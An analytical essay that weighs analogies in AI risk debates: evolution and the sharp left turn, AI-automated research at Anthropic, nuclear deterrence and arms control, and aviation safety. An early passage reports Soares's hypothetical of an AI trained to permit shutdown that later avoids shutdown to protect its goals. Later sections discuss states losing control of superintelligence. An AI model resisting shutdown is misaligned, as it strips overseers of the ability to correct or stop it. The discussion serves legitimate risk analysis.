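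3. The jump was large by ordinary measures. With machines, humans far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo carried.
4. In the new conditions, human drives no longer kept behaviour close to genetic fitness.
5. Developers are also pushing AI systems towards greater ability, so they should expect a similar jump and a similar failure.

Soares adds a reason that does not depend on history. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons work almost anywhere. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. He imagines a team that trains an AI to let certain video game characters switch it off. The training works well until the AI becomes much more capable and starts avoiding shutdown, which would interfere with its goals.

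This is a claim about learning, and it could be true even if humans had never evolved. Human evolution is supposed to make the jump itself believable, and Soares calls it the one real example we have. He also says he does not mean an AI improving its own design, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

### Learning lost at death

Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture, so each generation starts with better material to learn from.

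He supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that selection takes to make one. Pope rounds this to 1.2 billion. If only 1 part in 10,000 of that learning persists through culture, about 126,000 updates' worth remains, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

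The fraction that persists is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If only one part in a million persisted, culture would still be over a thousand times faster. It's harder to know whether one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection, which acts on a whole population at once. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more.

On this account, brains were already learning quickly, and the jump came when what they learned stopped being lost. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than deleting a billion steps of learning before each small change to the design. Pope concedes that they usually start each new model from scratch, but each model uses so much more computing power than the last that little is lost. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together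 would have used about 11% as much as the newest.

Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer process, as in evolution. One method spent 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner process than on the outer one, whereas evolution's ratio is about a billion. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

### The exploding cars

Pope illustrates his argument with a parable. Somebody warns a group of car engineers that bigger models may explode, because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. did. The engineers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and use landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have nothing to learn from those explosions. Pope says that, similarly, if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting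 AI.

The parable is itself an analogy in which EVO-Inc. stands for human evolution and the landmines stand for the loss of learning at death. The engineers can dismiss EVO-Inc. because they inspected the cars and found an obvious cause, landmines on the wheels. Nobody can inspect the human jump in ability that way. The parable explains why a known cause would matter, but it gives no reason to believe that Pope has found the cause of the human jump.

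Critics doubt that he has. Animals passed on some learning long before humans existed, for instance when the young imitated their parents. Passing on learning is so useful that it would be odd if selection had left nearly all the benefit unused until our ancestors came along. Something else may have changed first, such as the use of fire or easier cooperation, and made it worthwhile to pass on more. Or culture may have been a new search process, in which ideas compete and combine across many brains and outlast them all.

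We can't tell which story is right by looking at people today, because genes and culture have shaped each other for roughly ten thousand generations. Similarly, chihuahuas are much less dangerous than wolves, but that doesn't mean their wolf ancestors were already unusually harmless.

One critic imagines that the first piece of culture was a magic spell 128 bits long, about as much information as 16 typed characters, and that anyone who repeated it exactly gained a 50% advantage in fitness. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on that much information long before anyone found the right words. The jump would then have come from a lucky discovery rather than from a new ability to pass on culture, and AI systems might make such a discovery too.

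Pope can answer part of this. A young beaver may inherit a dam, but beavers don't hand down steadily better ways of building one. Most of his account would survive if he said that learning seldom accumulated, rather than that all of it was lost. A commenter on his essay raised a harder case. Farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups, which had the same kind of brain and also culture. Opening the bottleneck once does not explain that second jump, or the Industrial Revolution after it.

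### How much the human jump is worth as evidence

Other critics object that Pope's standard would exclude most reasoning from reference classes, because we know something about why most historical events happened, and the exact cause rarely recurs. They also argue that if human abilities had risen steadily over millions of years, we would presumably consider a sharp left turn in AI less likely, so the jump that did happen should make us consider one at least somewhat more likely.

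This is correct unless we are certain of Pope's explanation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that minds under steady pressure have a general tendency to jump in ability. If Pope is right about the cause, the human jump would have happened with or without that tendency. If he is wrong, we assume the probability of the human jump is 0.9 with the tendency and 0.3 without it. We invented these numbers to show how much depends on the explanation.

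| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Likelihood ratio of the human jump | Belief in a general tendency, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 59% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Pope's title denies that evolution provides any evidence, which fits only the last row. But evolution should still do very little to change the mind of someone who finds his explanation fairly convincing. To make the analogy stronger or weaker, one would have to learn more about early humans. Further resemblances between brains and neural networks would help only if they bore on what caused the jump.

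One can also accept much of Pope's history but doubt that AI lacks what caused the human jump in ability. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that human knowledge grew because people came up with ideas and passed them on, kept the ones that held up, and built new ideas on those. Pope's account covers only the first of these three. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data. In early 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models could hardly do this, because they had no good way to correct and extend their permanent knowledge as they worked. An AI that could do so would gain something that helped produce the human jump.

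Byrnes nevertheless agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach us much about it. He replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the human brain and its drives, tests her design in Africa, and returns 100,000 years later, surprised to find people taking Ozempic and exploring video game worlds. The story answers the objection that selection, unlike a developer, has no foresight. But Ev is fictional, so her surprise isn't evidence about real designers, and Byrnes concedes that developers can supervise their systems much more closely than she did.

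### AI research done by AI

Pope thought AI abilities could still rise rapidly if AI systems gathered their own new training data, or if they did AI research and eventually contributed more to it than humans. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities, since neither would suddenly make use of a huge amount of learning that had previously been wasted.

He also expected alignment to keep up. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, predicted that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, and suggested testing this on randomly chosen pairs. Such tests would be more informative than human prehistory, but they would cover only advances made by 2023. His critics reply that many fast copies of a human-level AI researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, and that AIs improving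 the training of other AIs would be quite similar to human culture.

By 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of the research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully designing and developing its own successor, and it wrote in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet." In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude was writing much of it. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

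The share of research that AI performs is a more direct measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes it as one of three measures to track publicly. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, and that AI collaborated on more than 90% of it.

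The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview employees and examine internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup was 1.9 times on the company's main index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

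Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was itself unsure how large the effect was. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the company's August report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2.

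The timing also invites suspicion, since the assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says that Anthropic commissioned it. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say that METR does not accept payment for its work. METR also criticized Anthropic in May, when it judged that an earlier company risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026).

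If the estimate is right, AI must be boosting researchers' labour by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If both had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three for algorithms. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In her simple model, experiments and labour matter equally, so the boost to labour has to be the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She thinks it may now be about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

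Cotra warns that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

A doubling is much smaller than the factor of 100,000 in Pope's calculation, though it took only about a year to appear. Whether it grows depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. We can learn almost nothing about either from human prehistory. Soares predicted that a single model's abilities would suddenly generalize while its alignment would not, and faster progress across a series of models does not show that this will happen.

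## Nuclear weapons

In policy debates, people seem to compare AI with nuclear weapons more than with anything else. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) judges that this analogy has "won out" over at least fifty others. People use it to make four separate arguments: that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war, that a government should race to build advanced AI first, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, that rival states can deter one another from building advanced AI, and that an international agency can control AI's ingredients as inspectors control uranium.

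Each argument uses a different part of nuclear history and requires its own prior association, so someone can consistently accept one and reject the others. A person who thinks AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war has a good reason to oppose a race to build AI.

### Scale of harm

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk went further, saying that AI is a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

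The statement compares AI risk with nuclear war as a priority and doesn't claim that the two work in similar ways. It also lists pandemics, which doesn't imply that AI is contagious. Nuclear war only indicates how high the priority should be, because readers already accept that governments should work hard to prevent it. Read this way, the statement depends little on analogy. Supporting it requires an estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction, which nuclear history can't provide.

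Critics object to the stronger claim that AI threatens us in the way that bombs do. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, says that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple. It warns that the comparison could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

The effects of a nuclear explosion follow from well-tested physics. The distance at which the blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful destroys them out to about twice the distance. No similar formula relates an AI model's size to the number of deaths it could cause. Gibbons lists several ways AI might do great harm, including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation. Each would happen through a different chain of events,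 usually involving a malicious person, and experts disagree about how much AI would help that person.

This contrast is less sharp for extinction, the subject of the statement. Nobody expects blast alone to kill everyone. The argument that nuclear war might come close to doing so depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Scientists still dispute how severe that cooling would be, but they disagree mostly about quantities, such as how much soot would rise and how long it would stay up, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a system would ever try to harm people at all.

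The years before the first bomb may be a better match for AI. Several works in Hatz's review study the period from 1938, when scientists discovered nuclear fission, to the first test in 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger early and urged his colleagues to keep their fission results secret. Katja Grace found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

Szilard's story shows that experts can be right about a weapon that does not exist yet. It doesn't show how often they are right, since people remember him as a prophet only because the bomb worked. He could also test his idea by measurement. A chain reaction grows if each fission releases enough neutrons to cause more than one further fission on average, and laboratories could count the neutrons. No comparable measurement would settle whether AI could cause human extinction.

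### The race to build it first

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across cognitive work. Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. His department also announced on social media that AI is the next Manhattan Project and that the United States will win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

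The argument behind these slogans is roughly this:

1. The first state to build the atomic bomb gained a large advantage over its rivals.
2. The United States was first because its government put money and scientists into a single secret project.
3. The first state to build AGI will gain a similar advantage.
4. The United States should therefore run a similar project for AGI.

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted about four years, from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It might have lasted longer if Soviet spies had not penetrated the project. Toby Ord, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, concludes from this that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not keep the key ideas about AI from leaking. He therefore rejects any plan to postpone safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because whoever was ahead would have little time to spare.

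The lead in AI may be much shorter than four years. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) report an argument by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated AI research could quickly get far ahead. They may be right, but their reply depends on how fast automated research would go, and the Manhattan Project provides no evidence about that.

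A more serious difference is what the winner gets. The bomb had no goals and could not act on its own, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state might lose control of a superintelligence, especially if it let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. A state that wins the race and then loses control has gained no advantage, so the conclusion depends on whether developers will have solved alignment in time. Supporters of a state project could answer that a government would be more careful than competing companies, but that is a safety argument, and rushing the project would weaken it.

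Governments also kept control of the bomb. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares the president to the heads of AI companies, who decide more or less alone when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the analogy helpful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But unlike a launch, which kills directly, a released model does harm later, through people who misuse it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay's objection to the nuclear analogy, that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. The Manhattan Project built a few bombs for the US government, whereas AI companies sell their product to the public, and some let anyone download it.

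In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the AI race, unlike the Manhattan Project, is driven by private fortunes and risky borrowing. He repeats a colleague's observation that the US government could have wound down the Manhattan Project without crashing the stock market. Stopping AI development now would cost investors far more. A state project is supposed to let the government set the pace, but a government might not dare to slow down an industry on which the stock market depends.

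Other states might also try to stop an AI Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against such a project partly because rivals who believed that it would give the United States permanent dominance would have a strong motive to sabotage it. The original Manhattan Project was secret and ran during a world war, when its targets were already enemies. A modern version would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

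People also draw very different lessons from the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and argues that China has learned this better than the United States. Common Dreams treats the project as a warning. Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but that threat was much smaller than they had believed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard, who had helped start the project, organized a petition urging restraint, but the United States used the bomb on Japan in August. The history therefore supports racing only if one also shows that the rival is close, and a country that misjudges this can start racing when it has no real competitor.

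Most scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race, in which being first is worth the most. In their model, spending on safety can sometimes increase the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is especially great when the competitors are closely matched. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but others can examine and change those assumptions, which makes it more informative than the slogan "arms race".

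### Deterrence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, in part because many of the weapons were on submarines that the enemy couldn't reliably find. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. Whoever attacked first would be destroyed too, so neither side had good reason to attack. This is mutual assured destruction, or MAD, and many people credit it with preventing a nuclear war.

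*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an AI equivalent of mutual assured destruction called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Knowing this gives each state less reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a standoff like this to arise anyway, and want governments to make it more stable by discussing what would provoke an attack, allowing inspections, and building data centres away from cities.

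Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works by punishment, since an attacker would suffer a loss much greater than anything it hoped to gain. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies first on denial, because sabotage takes away the AI project itself.

Suppose that a state values superintelligence at V, that the project costs c, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. The state will go ahead if (1 − s)V is more than c, so sabotage deters it only if

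s > 1 − c/V

If a state thinks success is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to make the attempt a bad bet. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, that rises to 99%. By contrast, if a state considering a nuclear first strike would suffer ten times as much from retaliation as it would gain from victory, a chance of retaliation of only about 9% makes the attack a bad bet. These ratios are illustrative, but they show that deterrence by sabotage gets harder as success becomes more valuable, while punishment can be made as severe as necessary.

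Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, a research organization, made the related objection that threatening to sabotage a state's AI project gives the state little reason to stop, because it loses about as much by giving up the project as by continuing and having it sabotaged. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a single author rather than a statement of the institute's position, suggests that the threat may still work if leaders are risk-averse. They might not want to bet a huge investment on a small chance of success, even if the average payoff is good. Otherwise the threat has to include attacks on other targets, which gives the state more to lose by continuing but makes a wider war more likely.

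Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. They call the comparison with MAD a "pedagogical parallel" and say that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. They want MAIM to last for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. They add that even a state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. This defence is reasonable, but it means the success of MAD is not evidence that MAIM would work.

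Hendrycks and Khoja offer a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. But none of these countries had nuclear weapons with which to respond. The United States was more restrained with great powers. It did not attack the Soviet programme while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and in the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's programme but held back. MAIM would require nuclear powers to attack one another's most valued projects. Hendrycks and Khoja could say that superintelligence would threaten a rival more than a few bombs did, since it might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether. If they are right, the history of preventive attacks is weak evidence both for and against MAIM.

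MIRI's essay sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Whether MAIM would work depends most on three of them: whether rivals can detect dangerous progress, agree on what counts as too much, and stop it.

#### Visible progress

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and seismographs can detect underground nuclear tests. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but they can't detect a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with less infrastructure than comparable American models required, partly by improving its algorithms. The article also describes a hypothetical case of the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service,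 takes this for a superintelligence project, and attacks.

Even observers with good access have trouble measuring AI progress. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, made from inside the company, ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times. A foreign intelligence agency would need a more precise estimate without that access, and its government might decide whether to go to war based on the result.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that weak security at AI companies makes it easier for states to spy on one another, which should make them less likely to attack by mistake, but also makes it easier for someone to steal the models. Cold War spying didn't involve quite the same trade-off, because a state didn't acquire a missile by photographing it.

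#### A clear threshold

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved. MIRI objects in an essay that states could approach this line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. AI already leads about a quarter of AI research at Anthropic. A rival that waited until the share reached 100% might attack too late, but if it attacked at 50%, it would have to explain why it had tolerated 49%.

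Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has yet tested the threat. This shows that vague threats can work, at least when everyone can recognize the event, such as a power cut across half a country. But a company's decision to let its AI systems work without supervision may leave no outward sign.

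#### A credible threat

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would currently be fairly easy. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, companies protect their secrets poorly, and only a few suppliers make the necessary chips. MIRI's essay argues that attacks would probably only delay a project, because a developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. The essay's author had also taken part in war games in which both sides sabotaged each other repeatedly and neither stopped.

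*Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence over a race, but expects deterrence to slow AI development rather than end it. If states learn to protect their AI projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles will be the only way left to stop those projects, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable. Under MAD, protecting a country's own weapons made the standoff more stable because it guaranteed retaliation, whereas under MAIM, protecting a country's AI projects makes sabotage less likely to work. People who apply Cold War strategy to AI without noticing this difference could easily do the wrong thing.

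MIRI's essay recommends moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see a violation more easily and would have more time to respond. An earlier line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, but it would also strengthen the comparison with nuclear weapons, because states would be monitoring physical equipment.

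### International control

The Baruch Plan, an early proposal for controlling the bomb that the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organization control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The researchers expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

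The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In Boudreaux's account, the treaty became possible because the two superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. AI powers have no such shared understanding yet, so if this account is right, copying the treaty's text won't be enough.

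The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested a similar agency for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested one modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants. Scholars in Hatz's review raise many objections to an "IAEA for AI". The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and private companies develop most AI. Governments also agree much less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

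Advocates of control have therefore looked for something physical to inspect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposes the specialized chips used to train AI models, and compares them to uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or high grade. Similarly, manufacturers fabricate chips, and developers use them to train a more or less capable model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and regulators could monitor both.

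The usual comparison of chips to uranium is slightly wrong because, as Sastry and colleagues note, chips do the processing and data is the material being processed. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge that enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This helps the argument, because enrichment capacity has been a major concern of nuclear inspectors. It determines a country's breakout time, the minimum time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

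Advanced chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company. An international group of nuclear suppliers restricts exports of equipment with both civilian and military uses, and each type of that equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Mauricio Baker, another scholar in Hatz's review, studied nuclear arms control and concluded that states might be able to verify AI agreements about as well as nuclear ones, provided they focus on hardware and start developing verification methods early.

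Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and that inspectors can't identify them by their emissions as they can uranium. Counting chips also doesn't reveal what they computed, and with present techniques states would probably find inspection of the computing itself too intrusive. Nuclear inspectors learn more from what they find because weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, so a large stock of it is a sign of intent, whereas the same AI model can help a hospital and a criminal.

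The worst problem with the nuclear analogy is that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. People who learn how to design a nuclear bomb still need uranium or plutonium, which is the main reason the spread of nuclear knowledge has produced so few nuclear states. A model's weights are the result of the expensive training process, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A state that steals the weights, or a person who downloads published ones, doesn't need the chips that trained the model, so the comparison between chips and centrifuges no longer holds once the weights are out.

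Even the training threshold may not remain useful for long, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that developers need for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two thirds every year, developers would need only about 4% of the original amount after three years, and a rule that once covered only a few companies would miss hundreds. Bomb designers have also found ways to use less material, but physics limits those savings much more tightly. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on chips will weaken over time, and suggest using the delay they provide to build defences.

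They also point out that in nearly 80 years no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon and few states have acquired one. They call the nuclear regime a "proof of concept" for governing a dangerous and desirable technology worldwide. This is a fair use of an existence proof, because it refutes the claim that states can never cooperate on such a technology. But we can't rerun history without the regime to see how much it contributed, and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite it.

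Nuclear governance also offers models other than an international agency. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Domestic rules can draw on the regulation of nuclear power plants instead of bombs. Some of Hatz's scholars want AI developers to follow a principle from nuclear regulation and show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit. Others want to borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Neither idea requires an AI model to resemble a warhead. But AI developers may be unable to estimate the risk. A nuclear engineer can work out how often a pump is likely to fail from the records of many similar pumps, while an AI developer may have no such records for a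 new system.

### Whether the comparison has to be close

Hatz thinks objections like these miss much of the comparison's value. She reviewed 43 works, which she found by searching academic databases and the web in English for nuclear terms combined with "artificial intelligence", and by checking reference lists. She included works that were mainly about governing AI or its risks and explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, and excluded those that made no recommendations or engaged too little with a nuclear case. The works fall into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

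Hatz thinks the nuclear case can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas without being a close match for AI. This is true, but the way she selected papers favours that conclusion. Someone who decided that nuclear history had nothing to teach about AI probably wouldn't have written a paper that met her criteria. Her review shows how scholars use the comparison but can't show how often their lessons are right, and she doesn't claim that it does.

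The three uses also need different amounts of support. A concept such as breakout time needs little, because it only helps people ask how long a state would take to turn permitted work into a dangerous capability, and the answer has to come from facts about AI. But a borrowed term can still mislead. The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" encouraged readers to judge the proposal by the standards of MAD, and Hendrycks and Khoja then had to explain why readers shouldn't.

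The failure of the Baruch Plan is a useful warning only if the Soviet Union rejected it for a reason that would also apply to AI, such as fear of permanent American dominance. Anyone who uses the warning has to show that this link between the reason and the rejection, known as a prior association, would also hold for AI. When a scholar concludes that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because software is hard to inspect, the evidence is the fact about software, and the nuclear policy only helped identify what to check.

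The nuclear comparison needs the least support when it is used only to show that a bold proposal is worth discussing. After Hiroshima, serious people considered giving up national control of atomic energy, so it isn't absurd to discuss something similar for AI. Their plan failed, though, which is also evidence about whether such a proposal would work. Hatz's defence therefore gives the comparison a different and useful purpose, but it doesn't support the arguments that AI is as dangerous as the bomb, that a state should race to build it, or that deterrence and inspections will work as they did in the Cold War.

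| Argument | What carries over | What fails | What conclusion is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could do as much harm as nuclear war | A possible catastrophe deserves attention before it happens | Known physics gives the effects of a bomb; experts dispute how AI would cause extinction, and whether it could | AI risk deserves high priority if separate evidence shows that it is likely enough |
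| A state should race to build AI first | A large state project can speed up a difficult technology | The bomb had no goals; private companies build and release AI; leads may be short | None in favour of racing without evidence about control and about how close rivals are |
| Rivals can deter each other from building superintelligence | States may threaten force against a project they fear; data centres are visible and vulnerable | Sabotage may only delay a project; progress in algorithms is hard to see; the threshold is unclear | Threats might slow a race, at some risk of war |
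| An international agency can control AI as it controls nuclear material | Advanced chips are physical, countable and made by few companies | Weights are copyable; chips emit no radiation; training needs less computing power over time | States could monitor large training projects for a while, if they first agree that they want to |

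## Aircraft

Both sides of the debate about AI risk compare AI with aircraft. The computer scientist Yann LeCun points out that engineers made jet travel extremely safe and expects them to do the same for AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors ask who would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Others want governments to test AI models before release and investigate their failures, as they do with airliners. That proposal appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, but it works only if regulators can recognize a safe model.

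### Safety through engineering

LeCun made the comparison in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as Meta's chief AI scientist. He was answering the fear that a developer will switch on a slightly flawed superintelligence and immediately lose control of it. He said this was like planning to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, which would obviously be stupid. His argument runs roughly as follows:

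1. A jet engine can fail in hundreds of ways, and early jets were dangerous.
2. Engineers made jets safe over decades by testing and refining them.
3. AI safety is also a complicated engineering problem.
4. Engineers will therefore make AI safe by refining it in the same way.

Commercial flying has a strong safety record. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a risk about 39 times lower. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

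The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows how engineers learned. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they thought most likely, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue.

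LeCun's argument from aircraft to AI depends on why crashes made jets safer. Each crash killed a limited number of people, investigators could find the cause, and airlines could stop flying the jets during the investigation. TIME's editors added a note to their interview with LeCun saying that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

The aircraft analogy fails if an AI failure could kill nearly everyone or permanently end human control, because nobody could then correct the mistake. Plane crashes have always left people able to investigate them. Even if only a small share of AI failures were beyond recovery, the risk would add up. Suppose engineers have to learn from a hundred serious failures, and each independently has a 1% chance of being beyond recovery. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the point.

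Harari made this objection at a festival in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he granted that people had also feared steam engines and aeroplanes and that "in the end it was okay". For AI, he said, "in the end is not good enough", because we might not survive the failed experiments along the way.

LeCun could reply that smaller failures will come first. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected warning events to lead to protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill 10% of the world's population. But optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. The expert forecasts implied that a deadly global AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

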